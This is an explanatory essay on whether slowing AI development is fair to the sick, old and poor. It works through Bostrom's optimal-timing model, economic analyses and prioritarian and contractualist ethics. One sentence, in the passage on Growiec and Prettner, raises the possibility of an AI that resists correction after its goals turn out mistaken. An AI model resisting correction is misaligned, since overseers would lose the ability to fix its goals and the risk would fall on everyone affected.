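# Slowing AI and the Worst Off: Prioritarian and Contractualist Objections

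## What slowing AI means and who would pay for the delay

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of advanced AI development, from a two-week wait to a complete halt. A temporary halt is called a pause. Most people who want a slowdown fear a catastrophe, meaning an event caused by AI that kills all or most people. They hope to use the extra time either to learn how to build superintelligence without losing control of it or to prevent anyone from building it at all. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Many of these people also expect that superintelligence, if it goes well, will cure diseases and make the world much richer. A patient with a year to live could therefore fairly ask them to justify to her a delay that means the cure arrives after her death. A parent too poor to pay for a child's medicine could ask them to justify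 delaying the wealth. The people with most reason to ask are disproportionately sick, old or poor, while a healthy thirty-year-old can expect to live long enough to benefit either way.

### From a two-week wait to a ban

How much anyone would lose depends on the kind of slowdown, and the proposals of late 2026 differ widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, announced on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has also delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and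 undesirable", partly because of what AI could do to advance medicine and reduce poverty.

Others want much more. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that getting the risk very low will take many years, and so would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligence, defined broadly enough to include AI that only matches humans across a wide range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

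The patient's question changes with the length of the delay. If the delay is short, the people who lose their lives are those who die between the day a cure would have come and the day it does. Under a permanent ban, the young and healthy also lose whatever only superintelligence could have provided.

### Why 170,000 a day is not the toll

About 170,000 people die every day, from all causes. The figure appears in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on whether people now alive would gain from an early launch, and it comes to some 62 million deaths a year. It is tempting to multiply it by the length of a proposed delay and call the result the number of people the delay would kill. That would be a mistake, for reasons that are easiest to see if we write out what the toll would actually be:

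lives lost to delay ≈ 170,000 × (days by which new treatments slip) × (share of deaths those treatments would prevent)

Delaying one stage of AI development by a given amount of time does not delay medicine by the same amount. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement, with other research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. On the same modelling, a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement in the models would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they concern AI milestones, so the delay to medicine would need a separate estimate.

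An earlier launch of superintelligence would remove only a share of background mortality, the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes without superintelligence. Someone would still have to find treatments, test them, manufacture them and get them to patients, and people already die of diseases for which cheap cures exist.

Finally, the formula counts only the lives lost to delay. If the slowdown also makes a catastrophe less likely, the lives this is expected to save must be subtracted from the total.

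None of this removes the objection. If treatments that would have prevented one death in ten arrived 60 days late, about a million people would die because of the delay. The one-in-ten share is only for illustration. The result is a tenth of what the naive multiplication gives, but we would still owe a great many people an explanation.

### One dose, two patients

Whether there is a good explanation depends on what one thinks morality is about. Four views matter most here, and an example helps to separate them. A clinic has one dose of a medicine. Joan, who has been ill since childhood and has never had much money, would gain eight more years of life from it. Peter, who has had a comfortable and healthy life until now, would gain ten. Someone who only counts years would give the dose to Peter.

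A person-affecting view judges choices by how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway, not by how many people come to exist. Joan and Peter both count, but suppose Peter would have two children if he lived. If he dies, those children never exist, so nobody misses out, and the happy lives they would have had give the clinic no extra reason to choose him. On this view, an AI catastrophe would be terrible because it would kill billions of people, but the fact that later generations would never exist would not add to the loss.

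Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. Joan's eight years outweigh Peter's ten if a year for her counts more than 1.25 times as much as a year for him. Prioritarians disagree about how much extra weight the worse off should get and about who the worst off are. The worst off are those with the lowest well-being, but one can measure that at a moment, over the years people have left, or over a whole life. The choice matters a lot because a rich woman of 85 with a month to live is among the worst off if we count only the years ahead of her, but among the best off if we count her whole life.

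Contractualism, the view T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that our acts must be justifiable to each person. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Joan has a complaint against the principle "give the dose to whoever gains the most years". A complaint is a person's own reason for objecting, and it is stronger the more that person stands to lose. Joan would lose eight years, and she can also object that she has had less than Peter all along. Peter would lose ten years under the opposite principle. A contractualist compares their complaints one to one and asks whose is stronger.

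Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are a leading, or the leading, moral consideration in what we do now. If Peter, one of the two patients, were a virologist whose work would slightly lower the chance of a pandemic that ends humanity, a longtermist could give him the dose for that reason alone, since even a small change in that chance affects an enormous number of possible future lives.

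Aggregation means adding up different people's gains or losses, so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. Suppose the clinic could instead dilute the dose and cure a million people's mild headaches. Anyone who aggregates without limit has to accept that curing some number of headaches would outweigh helping Joan. Scanlon's contractualist doesn't, because no single headache sufferer has a complaint nearly as strong as Joan's. A slowdown is a harder case because death is at stake on both sides. Some people may lose all the years they would have had, in return for a somewhat smaller risk of death for everyone.

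The other distinction is between judging a choice ex ante, by each person's chances beforehand, and judging it ex post, by how people's lives turn out in each possible outcome. If the clinic tosses a coin for the dose, Joan and Peter get the same even chance of living ex ante. Ex post, one of them dies however the coin lands, and that person loses everything the dose could give. Much of the dispute over slowing AI has the same structure, because a slowdown might improve most people's odds of a long life even though particular people will die who would have lived without it.

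### The argument that delay costs lives

Versions of the patient's objection are older than the present worry about AI. *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom 2002, republished in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2005) describes a kingdom that sends a hundred thousand people every evening to be eaten by a dragon. The dragon stands for ageing, and the fable doesn't involve AI. Officials and moralists have long accepted the tribute when engineers work out how to build a missile that could kill the dragon. The king eventually backs them, and when the dragon dies he is distraught that they began so late. Bostrom draws the lesson that in the search for a cure for ageing "time equals life", at about 70 lives a minute, or roughly the dragon's quota of a hundred thousand a day.

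"The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" argues for hurrying, but supporters of an AI slowdown could cite one of the king's decisions. Seven days before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells him that the missile is ready. Firing it that night would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back about four years, so he sends her back to check everything again. At 100,000 deaths a day, four years is about 146 million deaths, so the week's delay saves lives on balance if the extra checks lower the chance of a miss by at least half a percentage point. A failure with AI could be worse than the king's, since a catastrophe might leave nobody to try again. But the king knew that his delay would last a week, while an AI slowdown might have no fixed end.

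In Nick Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", on the night the missile is to be launched at the dragon, a young clerk begs the king to stop the last train to the mountain because his father is on it. The king refuses. The father is an identified life, meaning a known individual in danger. Most of the people who would die because of an AI slowdown are statistical lives, an unknown few among many who each face a small risk, so no one can plead for them individually as the clerk does for his father.

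Kelsey Piper, a journalist, applied the argument to AI in "The Costs of Caution" (2023). A man on Twitter had objected to calls for a moratorium on AI development because people with terminal illnesses could not wait. Piper wanted AI development to go much more slowly but thought the objection deserved full consideration. Piper points out that five million families a year bury a child under five and that hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty. AI that could do a scientist's whole job might provide the equivalent of hundreds of millions of top biomedical researchers, up from tens of thousands. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then expect a good chance of one within years of such AI. Piper's own grandparents were in their nineties, and faster AI was perhaps their best chance of living more than a few years longer. Piper still favored caution, because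 a catastrophe would be irreversible.

Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", posted that October, contains no such weighing. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives", he wrote in a passage that Fortune (2023) quoted, and he went on to call deaths that the missing AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen is a founder and general partner of Andreessen Horowitz (Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so he stood to lose money from the policies he was condemning.

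The factual premise is nearly the same as Piper's, but the word "murder" is new, and it is hard to defend. A murderer intends someone's death, whereas a legislator who slows AI to prevent deaths, foreseeing that some patients will die waiting, is in the position of Bostrom's king. One can think the king chose wrongly without thinking him a murderer. A 2023 commentary in Fortune made two other replies. It questioned whether anyone was seriously asking to slow AI in science and medicine, and it raised the lives that AI might end. The second reply still stands, but the first is weaker now because, although nobody in the 2026 debate is campaigning against cancer research, a ban as broad as the one Sanders and Casar propose would very likely cover the all-purpose artificial scientist on which Piper's hopes rested.

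By autumn 2026 several heads of AI companies were themselves calling for a slower pace, and replies soon followed. On 28 September TIME published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026). Its author, Ravi Kumar S, is apparently the executive who took over the IT services company Cognizant in 2023, which would give him a business interest in the spread of AI. In November the trade magazine *Medical Economics* published a medical case against slowing AI, *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives* (Newton, 2026). In the article, Newton discloses running a company that assembles patients' medical histories from the different places that treated them, and so has a stake in how hospitals take up new software.

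Newton's evidence is much more concrete than anything in the manifesto. At five hospitals, an AI system monitored the vital signs and laboratory results of 590,736 patients for sepsis, a reaction to infection that kills quickly if treatment starts late. Mortality was 18.7% lower where a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 29% more cancers with no increase in false alarms. The Swedish result is stronger because the women were randomly assigned. The sepsis comparison was not randomized, so patients whose alerts got a quick response may have differed in other ways from the rest.

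These results concern narrow tools that already exist, and a rule about when a frontier model may help build its successor would not affect software that reads mammograms. Newton partly recognizes this, and asks anyone who means only frontier models to say so and write an exemption for medicine. Amodei and Lifland do mean frontier development, so they could exempt existing devices without giving anything up. But that exemption would not help patients whose hope is a cure that no one has discovered yet. There are no trials to cite on behalf of those patients, only forecasts like Piper's.

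Newton is more convincing about who would be harmed by a delay. In the column's examples, caution harms a patient in a community hospital whose sepsis alert never fires and a woman whose tumour goes unseen until the next screening, not the executives who ask for the delay. Piper, at least, could name relatives of her own who might die because of it.

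## The case that people alive today gain from an early launch

Piper and Newton argue from forecasts and examples, while Nick Bostrom, who wrote the dragon fable, has since turned the same worry into a calculation. In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if all that matters is how long and how well people now alive get to live. The answer is often "soon", even at odds of disaster that most people would find appalling. This surprised readers who knew Bostrom's earlier work on the enormous number of future people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. The paper doesn't count those people because it takes a person-affecting view.

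### An operation for a fatal condition

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. A patient with advanced heart disease expects to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying on any given day. A bypass operation might kill her, or it might give her many healthy years. Someone playing roulette can safely stop, but this patient has no safe option, and in the long run neither does anyone else alive. She still has to decide when to have the operation, which depends on how fast she is declining and whether a better surgeon will soon be free.

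Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left (a global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30). After a successful launch, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

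(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between today and never, though, and safety research might make a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom's timing model gives the number of years a person can expect to live if the launch happens t years from now:

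E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

Here m0 is background mortality, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 (2.5%) a year to match the 40 years of life left. The yearly chance of dying after a successful launch is m1, or 1/1,400. The chance that a launch today would kill everyone is p0, and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance. If it falls by a tenth each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

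The part before the plus sign counts the years a person can expect before the launch. The part after it multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that the launch goes well, and then by the 1,400 years that would follow. Waiting makes success likelier but leaves fewer people alive to enjoy it. The two effects balance at

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

and if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

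Suppose the risk today is 20% and falls by 10% a year. The top of the fraction is 0.2 × (0.025 + 0.105), or about 0.0261, and the bottom is about 0.0243. Their ratio is 1.07, whose logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives a best wait of 0.67 years, or eight months. Launching then, at the best time for people now alive, would still carry an 18.6% risk of killing them all.

But those eight months make little difference to expected lifespan, which is 1,120 years with a launch today, 1,121 after eight months, and 1,094 after five years. Waiting five years therefore shortens expected lifespan by about 2% and lowers the risk of catastrophe to 11.8%. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival, apart from their own lifespan, would probably accept that trade.

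Very fast and very slow safety progress both favor an early launch. Take a starting risk of 50%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best time to launch is now, because people would die waiting for an improvement that hardly comes. If it falls by 90% a year, the best wait is 1.7 years, since the danger is soon small and there is no reason to go on waiting. In between, at 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. When the starting risk is very high, even slow progress can justify a long delay: an 80% risk falling by 1% a year calls for 14 years. (Bostrom's table also has 14 years for a 95% risk, which looks like a slip, as the formula gives about 31.)

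Three refinements change these waits. The table adds them one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| What the model includes | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A 3% yearly discount on future years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| Diminishing returns to extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

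Discounting means that a year of life counts for less the further off it is. Bostrom has in mind pure impatience, since the model already accounts for the chance of dying first. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years expected after a successful launch shrink to the equivalent of 33, and the 40 expected without a launch shrink to 18, so success no longer doubles the value of people's remaining years. This lowers the highest risk worth taking in the now-or-never choice from 97% to about 44%.

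A better life after the launch favors launching earlier, but only up to a point, because people have to survive to enjoy it and a safer launch improves their chances. With the table's discount rate and pace of safety progress, even an infinitely good life could not justify launching at once if the risk were above 34%. If life after the launch would be much better, impatience also starts to favor speed, because waiting delays that better life.

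Diminishing returns mean that ten more years matter less to someone who already expects 1,390 than to someone who expects 30. Bostrom points out that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left, and the model's setting for diminishing returns, which comes from health economics, fits that refusal. But the setting is mild, because a person it described would take the coin toss once winning multiplied the value of their remaining life by a little more than two and a half. Plenty of people would surely still refuse, and for them the best wait is longer than the one in the last row of the table.

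Bostrom's fuller model separates the years before superintelligence is ready from any pause between that point and its release. Researchers could learn a lot from studying the actual system, so Bostrom assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months of the pause, 25% a year for the following year and more slowly after that. If superintelligence is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year in the meantime, a starting risk of 20% justifies a pause of under four months, and one of 50% justifies 1.3 years. If people could also shorten the five years, then at a 20% risk they would do best to finish the system as soon as possible and pause for 1.3 years before releasing it. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The conclusion depends on rapid safety progress early in the pause, and the 70% rate is an assumption.

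### What a year of delay must buy

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.76%, die each year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, and if only people alive today count, a year's delay must cut the chance of catastrophe by roughly three quarters of a percentage point to be worth it.

People have proposed figures of 1% and 0.1% in answer to different questions. The 1% comes from a discussion beneath Matthew Barnett's essay *The standard case for delaying AI* (2025). Barnett imagined a ten-year pause that halved a 2% risk. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the population, would die during the pause, and in return everyone's risk would fall by one percentage point. A commenter who worried more about AI conceded that a pause must remove at least about one percentage point of risk a year to be worthwhile for anyone who gives future lives no weight. But the commenter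 did give them some weight, and expected a pause to remove notably more than one point a year.

The 0.1% comes from a separate online exchange and reflects many more considerations. The commenter who proposed it thought that most people care more about children growing up and humanity having a future than about defeating old age. The commenter also allowed for a chance, which they guessed was 1% a year, that some outside shock would leave AI in worse hands during a long delay. Without such shocks, they would have accepted only 0.002%. Another participant guessed that society would endorse about 0.01%, and a third thought the common-sense figure was closer to 1%, since people spend much more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. The highest figure is 500 times the lowest, and most of the gap comes from disagreement about what to value rather than about AI.

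A society that accepted a 1% chance of extinction every year for the sake of faster progress would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century (0.99 to the power of 100). This is one reply to the 1% figure, but it applies to a gamble that people keep repeating. If they launch superintelligence once and survive, they may never have to make that trade again.

Bostrom's model sets a higher bar for delay than any of these figures. At a 20% risk, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is falling by more than 1.9 percentage points a year. The bar is this high mainly because the model sets m0, the annual risk of death, at 2.5% for a person with 40 years left. Such a person has a lower chance than that of dying this year, because most of the danger comes at the end of life. Applied to the world's population, a 2.5% rate would mean about 205 million deaths next year, more than three times the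 real number. Replacing m0 with the actual death rate of 0.76%, and changing nothing else, lengthens the best wait in the worked example from eight months to about eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since people now alive will die at a rising rate as they age. Still, the model clearly exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

### Wealth loses its value faster than years do

"The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, approaches the same trade-off through economic growth. In the paper, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If AI also lowers death rates, the total risk worth taking rises greatly.

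Houlden (2024), in a summary of Jones's paper also titled *The AI Dilemma*, explains that the risk worth taking depends on whether the value of consumption has a ceiling. Suppose growth became so explosive that consumption reached infinity in a finite time. If more consumption always added value without limit, the gain would be infinite, and any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking. Surveys in the United States put the value of an extra year of life at about 6 times a person's average yearly consumption. In two of the three versions Houlden considers, unlimited wealth could raise this figure to at most 7 in one and 6.5 in the other. People offered limitless wealth but no extra years should then refuse any chance of death above one in seven in the first version, or one in thirteen in the second.

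That ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives, because a person who is already rich can still gain a great deal from another healthy century. This is the main reason Bostrom arrives at such high tolerable risks.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses the slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Their planner compares a world where people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one where AI runs the economy and growth approaches the pace of computing hardware, historically 20–30% a year. With the degree of risk aversion they find most realistic, the planner would give up a great deal to remove even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build such AI if any risk remained. The result reverses only if the value of consumption has no upper limit.

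This doesn't refute Bostrom, since Growiec and Prettner measure welfare by consumption and don't count longer lives, the source of nearly all of Bostrom's gain. But they include a danger that Bostrom's model leaves out. An AI that starts with good goals might later resist correction when those goals turn out to be mistaken, so a catastrophe could come long after a launch that seemed to go well. Bostrom's model assumes a single moment of danger followed by centuries of safety. If a 1% yearly risk of extinction remained after a successful launch, the expected 1,400 years would fall to 93, and the eight-month wait would become nearly six years.

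A later paper by Jones, *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025), estimates how much people should spend on making AI safer. In most of its scenarios, they should spend at least 1% of GDP every year for a decade, even if future generations count for nothing. The average across its simulations is above 8%. So people who care only about the living have a strong reason to pay for safety work, whatever they think about how fast AI should be developed.

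### If nobody lives to 1,400

Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young adults. But the figure is also very optimistic, because it requires medicine to stop ageing altogether for the average person in the world, not just for those who can pay. If a successful launch instead raised remaining life expectancy to 100 years, the best wait in the worked example would be about five years. With an increase to only 60 years, it would be almost eleven.

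In the models, failure also means that everyone dies. Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive, in which case an even higher chance of building one would be tolerable. Commenters on the paper pointed out that survival could be worse than death, for example if a few people used a superintelligence to rule everyone else permanently. No version of the model allows for that outcome, and including it would lower the risk worth taking.

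Ageing research might also succeed without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most people now alive could still expect to see it. One commenter complained that the paper treats this possibility as a side calculation when it is the obvious other way to save the same lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait optimal, but noted that progress so far has been slow and that AI might be what speeds it up.

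### Killing 97% for certain

A footnote in Bostrom's paper started a sharper dispute by saying that the probability of doom could stand more generally for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. A commenter pointed out that if a 97% chance that everyone dies is acceptable, so is the certain death of 97% of people, provided that the other 3% get their 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second bargain monstrous, though it is arguably the better of the two, because the survivors could rebuild and humanity would go on.

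Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, not that a risk that high is acceptable. The later models take more into account. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, even if the numbers are the same. Such a lottery would also give people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes.

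The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date comes when the risk is still 32%, and few people would agree to kill 32% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Bostrom's point about unequal outcomes partly answers this objection, because in a shared gamble nobody lives at the expense of someone else who dies. But the objection succeeds against anyone who treats expected years of life as a sufficient reason to launch.

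### What people want besides more years

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), thinks the paper misjudges what people want. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking about AI, suggests asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He doubts they would accept 95%, 20%, or even 1%. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but it seems likely to be right.

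Part of the explanation may be that people care about their children. Bostrom allows that a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. But younger people also love parents and grandparents who wouldn't live to see a later launch, so he expects the two concerns to roughly cancel out. They do only if people care as much about their parents as about their children, and many parents would say they care more about their children.

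People may also want the world to go on. Bostrom told commenters that this wish belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimize the risk of extinction, which he had set aside. He answered the charge that no society uses his paper's reasoning by saying that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all future people equally. They spend far more on the living than on storing nuclear waste safely or preventing climate change. That is true, but a society can care much less about future people than about its own members and still care a good deal whether there are any. A commenter added that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything on slim hopes of immortality. The simple model compares 1,400 years of life with 40, so it favors any gamble with better than about a 1-in-35 chance of success.

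Häggström also finds it shocking that the paper doesn't mention consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he would want a solid majority of the world's population to support any decision to build superintelligence. Bostrom replied to a similar comment that a patient makes the final decision about surgery and can still use an analysis of the odds. But here the patients are the world's eight billion people, and most of them may have no say. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to be made by a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk.

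Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, since he can always say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom did tell a commenter that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the one he would endorse all things considered, and that he studies it because it may form part of a more complicated truth. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it is less consistent with his claim in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". He is more careful in the conclusion, where he warns that a badly run pause could do harm, but also that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

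These calculations are all for an average person with 40 years left to live. A woman of 85 has far fewer and would want an earlier launch than her grandson would. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people like her shortens the optimal delay further.

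## The prioritarian case for speed

Prioritarians would give the 85-year-old woman's interests more weight than her grandson's in deciding when to launch superintelligence, provided she is worse off. Bostrom's conclusion that giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay follows fairly easily once we agree on who they are, but that is much harder to agree on than it sounds.

### What priority adds

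In *Prioritarianism*, Arneson imagines a bowl of gelato that will go to waste unless it is given to either Felicity or Dolores. Felicity is rich, successful and happy in her family, and her lifetime well-being is 10,000 units. Dolores has been mentally ill since adolescence and often homeless, and her lifetime well-being is 800. Felicity would gain three units from the gelato, and Dolores, who has bad teeth, would gain only one. Utilitarians have to give it to Felicity because they want the largest total, but Arneson would give it to Dolores because she is so much worse off.

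Prioritarians can put this in a formula by adjusting each person's well-being before they add:

value of an outcome = g(w1) + g(w2) + … + g(wN)

Here w1 is the first person's well-being, w2 the second's, and so on for all N people. The function g always increases, so benefiting someone is always good. But g flattens as well-being rises, so the same benefit adds less when it goes to someone better off. If g is the square root, Dolores's one unit adds 0.0177 to the total and Felicity's three add 0.0150. Dolores therefore gets the gelato, but Felicity would get it if she stood to gain four units.

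Derek Parfit distinguished this view from egalitarianism in the lecture "Equality or Priority?" (1995). In a passage that Arneson quotes, Parfit pointed out that people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, Dolores's gain matters more because her life is bad, whether or not anyone else's is better. If a successful launch gave rich people centuries of extra life and everyone else a few decades, an egalitarian would think the wider gap bad in itself. A prioritarian would see only gains, but would regret that so much went to the people who needed it least.

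Priority for the worse off is also different from the diminishing returns in Bostrom's models, which concern only how much a person gains from extra years. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a hundred-dollar bill, which a poor person can usually put to better use than a rich one. Utilitarians would give it to the poor person for that reason alone. But if the rich person has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, both might gain equally. Utilitarians would then be indifferent, but prioritarians would still give it to the poor person. An extra year for someone who has few left might therefore count for more both because the benefit is bigger and because the person is worse off.

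Matthew Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, applies the formula to government rules that reduce the risk of death, such as those on air pollution, car design and pandemics. Regulators mostly use cost-benefit analysis, which in its textbook form measures the value of a person's safety by what that person would pay for it, and rich people can pay more. In a simulation based on American incomes and death rates, Adler found that under this method a small cut in a 60-year-old's risk of dying counts 18.4 times as much for a top earner as for a low earner. Under utilitarianism the ratio is 2.3, which still favors the top earner because money makes the extra years better. Under the prioritarian formula, with the g that Adler chose, the cut counts more for the low earner.

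This g flattens much faster than a square root, so someone with half the well-being of another person gets four times the weight. Adler calls this a moderate degree of priority, though it would make Dolores's single unit outweigh more than 150 of Felicity's. Prioritarians who agree on the formula can therefore draw very different conclusions from it.

### Three generations and one launch date

Bostrom's timing formula shows how far people's interests diverge when they have different numbers of years left to live. Suppose an 85-year-old grandmother has five years left, her daughter has the average 40, and her 20-year-old grandson has 60. As before, the risk that a launch kills everyone is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. For the grandmother, the quantity in square brackets is 0.31, which is below 1, so she should want a launch at once. It is 1.07 for her daughter and 1.53 for her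 grandson, so both should want to wait.

| | Years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Years expected if launch is now | Years expected if launch is in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 5 | None | 1,120 | 549 |
| Daughter | 40 | 8 months | 1,120 | 1,104 |
| Grandson | 60 | 4 years | 1,120 | 1,142 |

At these odds, anyone with less than about 37 years left to live does best with no delay. The grandmother would want to wait only if the risk were above 65%. She also has far more to lose from a badly timed launch than her grandson does. Waiting until the date that is best for him adds 2% to his expected remaining years but halves hers, because she would probably die before the launch.

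But the formula understates what the grandson gains from waiting. It uses a constant yearly risk of death of about 1.7%, whereas Bostrom's own figure for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries is 0.07%. With that figure, a four-year wait is worth 97 years to him instead of 22, and six people in his position would together gain more than his grandmother lost. He would also want to wait well beyond four years. His yearly risk is already 0.07%, the level a successful launch would bring it to, so he has little reason to hurry until it rises with age.

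### Less to lose and less time to wait

Bostrom gives two reasons why the worse off should want an earlier launch. First, the old and the sick can't easily wait for better odds. A man with a year to live who turns down a launch at 20% risk will die before the risk falls to 10%. Second, people who are poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and the future is discounted at 3% a year, the highest risk worth taking is 44% for someone whose life would become longer but no better, 72% for someone whose life would also become twice as good, and 86% for someone whose life would also become four times as good.

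Bostrom does not calculate how much priority would shorten the best wait, but his formula allows a rough estimate. In the example, the best wait was about eleven years at the world's actual death rate of 0.76% a year. Counting the people who die each year twice as much as everyone else would have the same effect as doubling the death rate, and would cut the best wait to about five years. They would have to count about 3.6 times as much for it to fall to zero. A square-root g applied to years remaining would give the grandmother 2.8 times the weight of her daughter. So even fairly mild priority for people near death could greatly shorten a long wait, but justifying an immediate launch would take stronger priority.

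Bostrom thinks poor people tend to have less time left to live than rich people, even though populations in poor countries are younger. Life expectancy at birth in the richest countries can exceed that in the poorest by more than 25 years. The gap is smaller when one compares the remaining years of people now alive, but he thinks it does not close. He therefore rejects the objection that concern for the world's poor favors delay because the young can wait longer.

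This is doubtful for some countries. Bostrom roughly estimated the years people have left, for the world as a whole, by subtracting the median age from life expectancy. In Japan, where life expectancy is about 85 and the median age about 49, that leaves 36 years. In Niger, where the figures are roughly 61 and 16, it leaves 45. Niger's people are far poorer, but on this crude measure they have more time left. The case for hurrying on their behalf would have to rest on how much superintelligence could improve their lives, which depends on whether its benefits would reach them.

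Giving priority to the old also has a side effect that favors delay. If the grandmother's interests count for more, and she has an interest in her grandson's survival, then his safety counts for more too. Bostrom mentions this effect but expects it to be small.

### Is the grandmother worse off?

Whether priority favors speed depends on how a person's lifespan affects how well off they are. Bostrom considers four answers, and the table applies them to the grandmother and her grandson. The last column gives the number of people in the grandson's position who would together outweigh her in a choice between launching now and waiting four years. The calculation uses the square root for g and follows Bostrom in weighting each person by how they would fare without superintelligence. If no one gets priority, the number is six.

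| What makes someone better off | Grandmother | Grandson | Grandsons needed to outweigh her |
|---|---|---|---|
| More years remaining | 5 | 60 | 21 |
| More years already had | 85 | 20 | 3 |
| A longer total lifespan | 90 | 80 | 6 |
| A "full cup" of about 70 years | Full | 50 years short | 1 |

If only remaining years count, the grandmother is very badly off, and priority for the worst off strongly favors an early launch. Being about to fall ill and die does seem unfortunate, but this measure leaves out her life so far, including whether her 85 years were good ones. Arneson and Adler both measure well-being over whole lives, and Adler devotes a chapter to defending that choice.

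If we measure how well off people are by the years they have already lived, the young are worse off, which favors delay, although concern for people who are badly off in other ways might still favor speed overall. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong measure. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at 30. A therapy would let either live to 50, but there is only enough for one of them. It seems implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim merely because he has lived less so far, since each would live to 30 without the therapy and to 50 with it.

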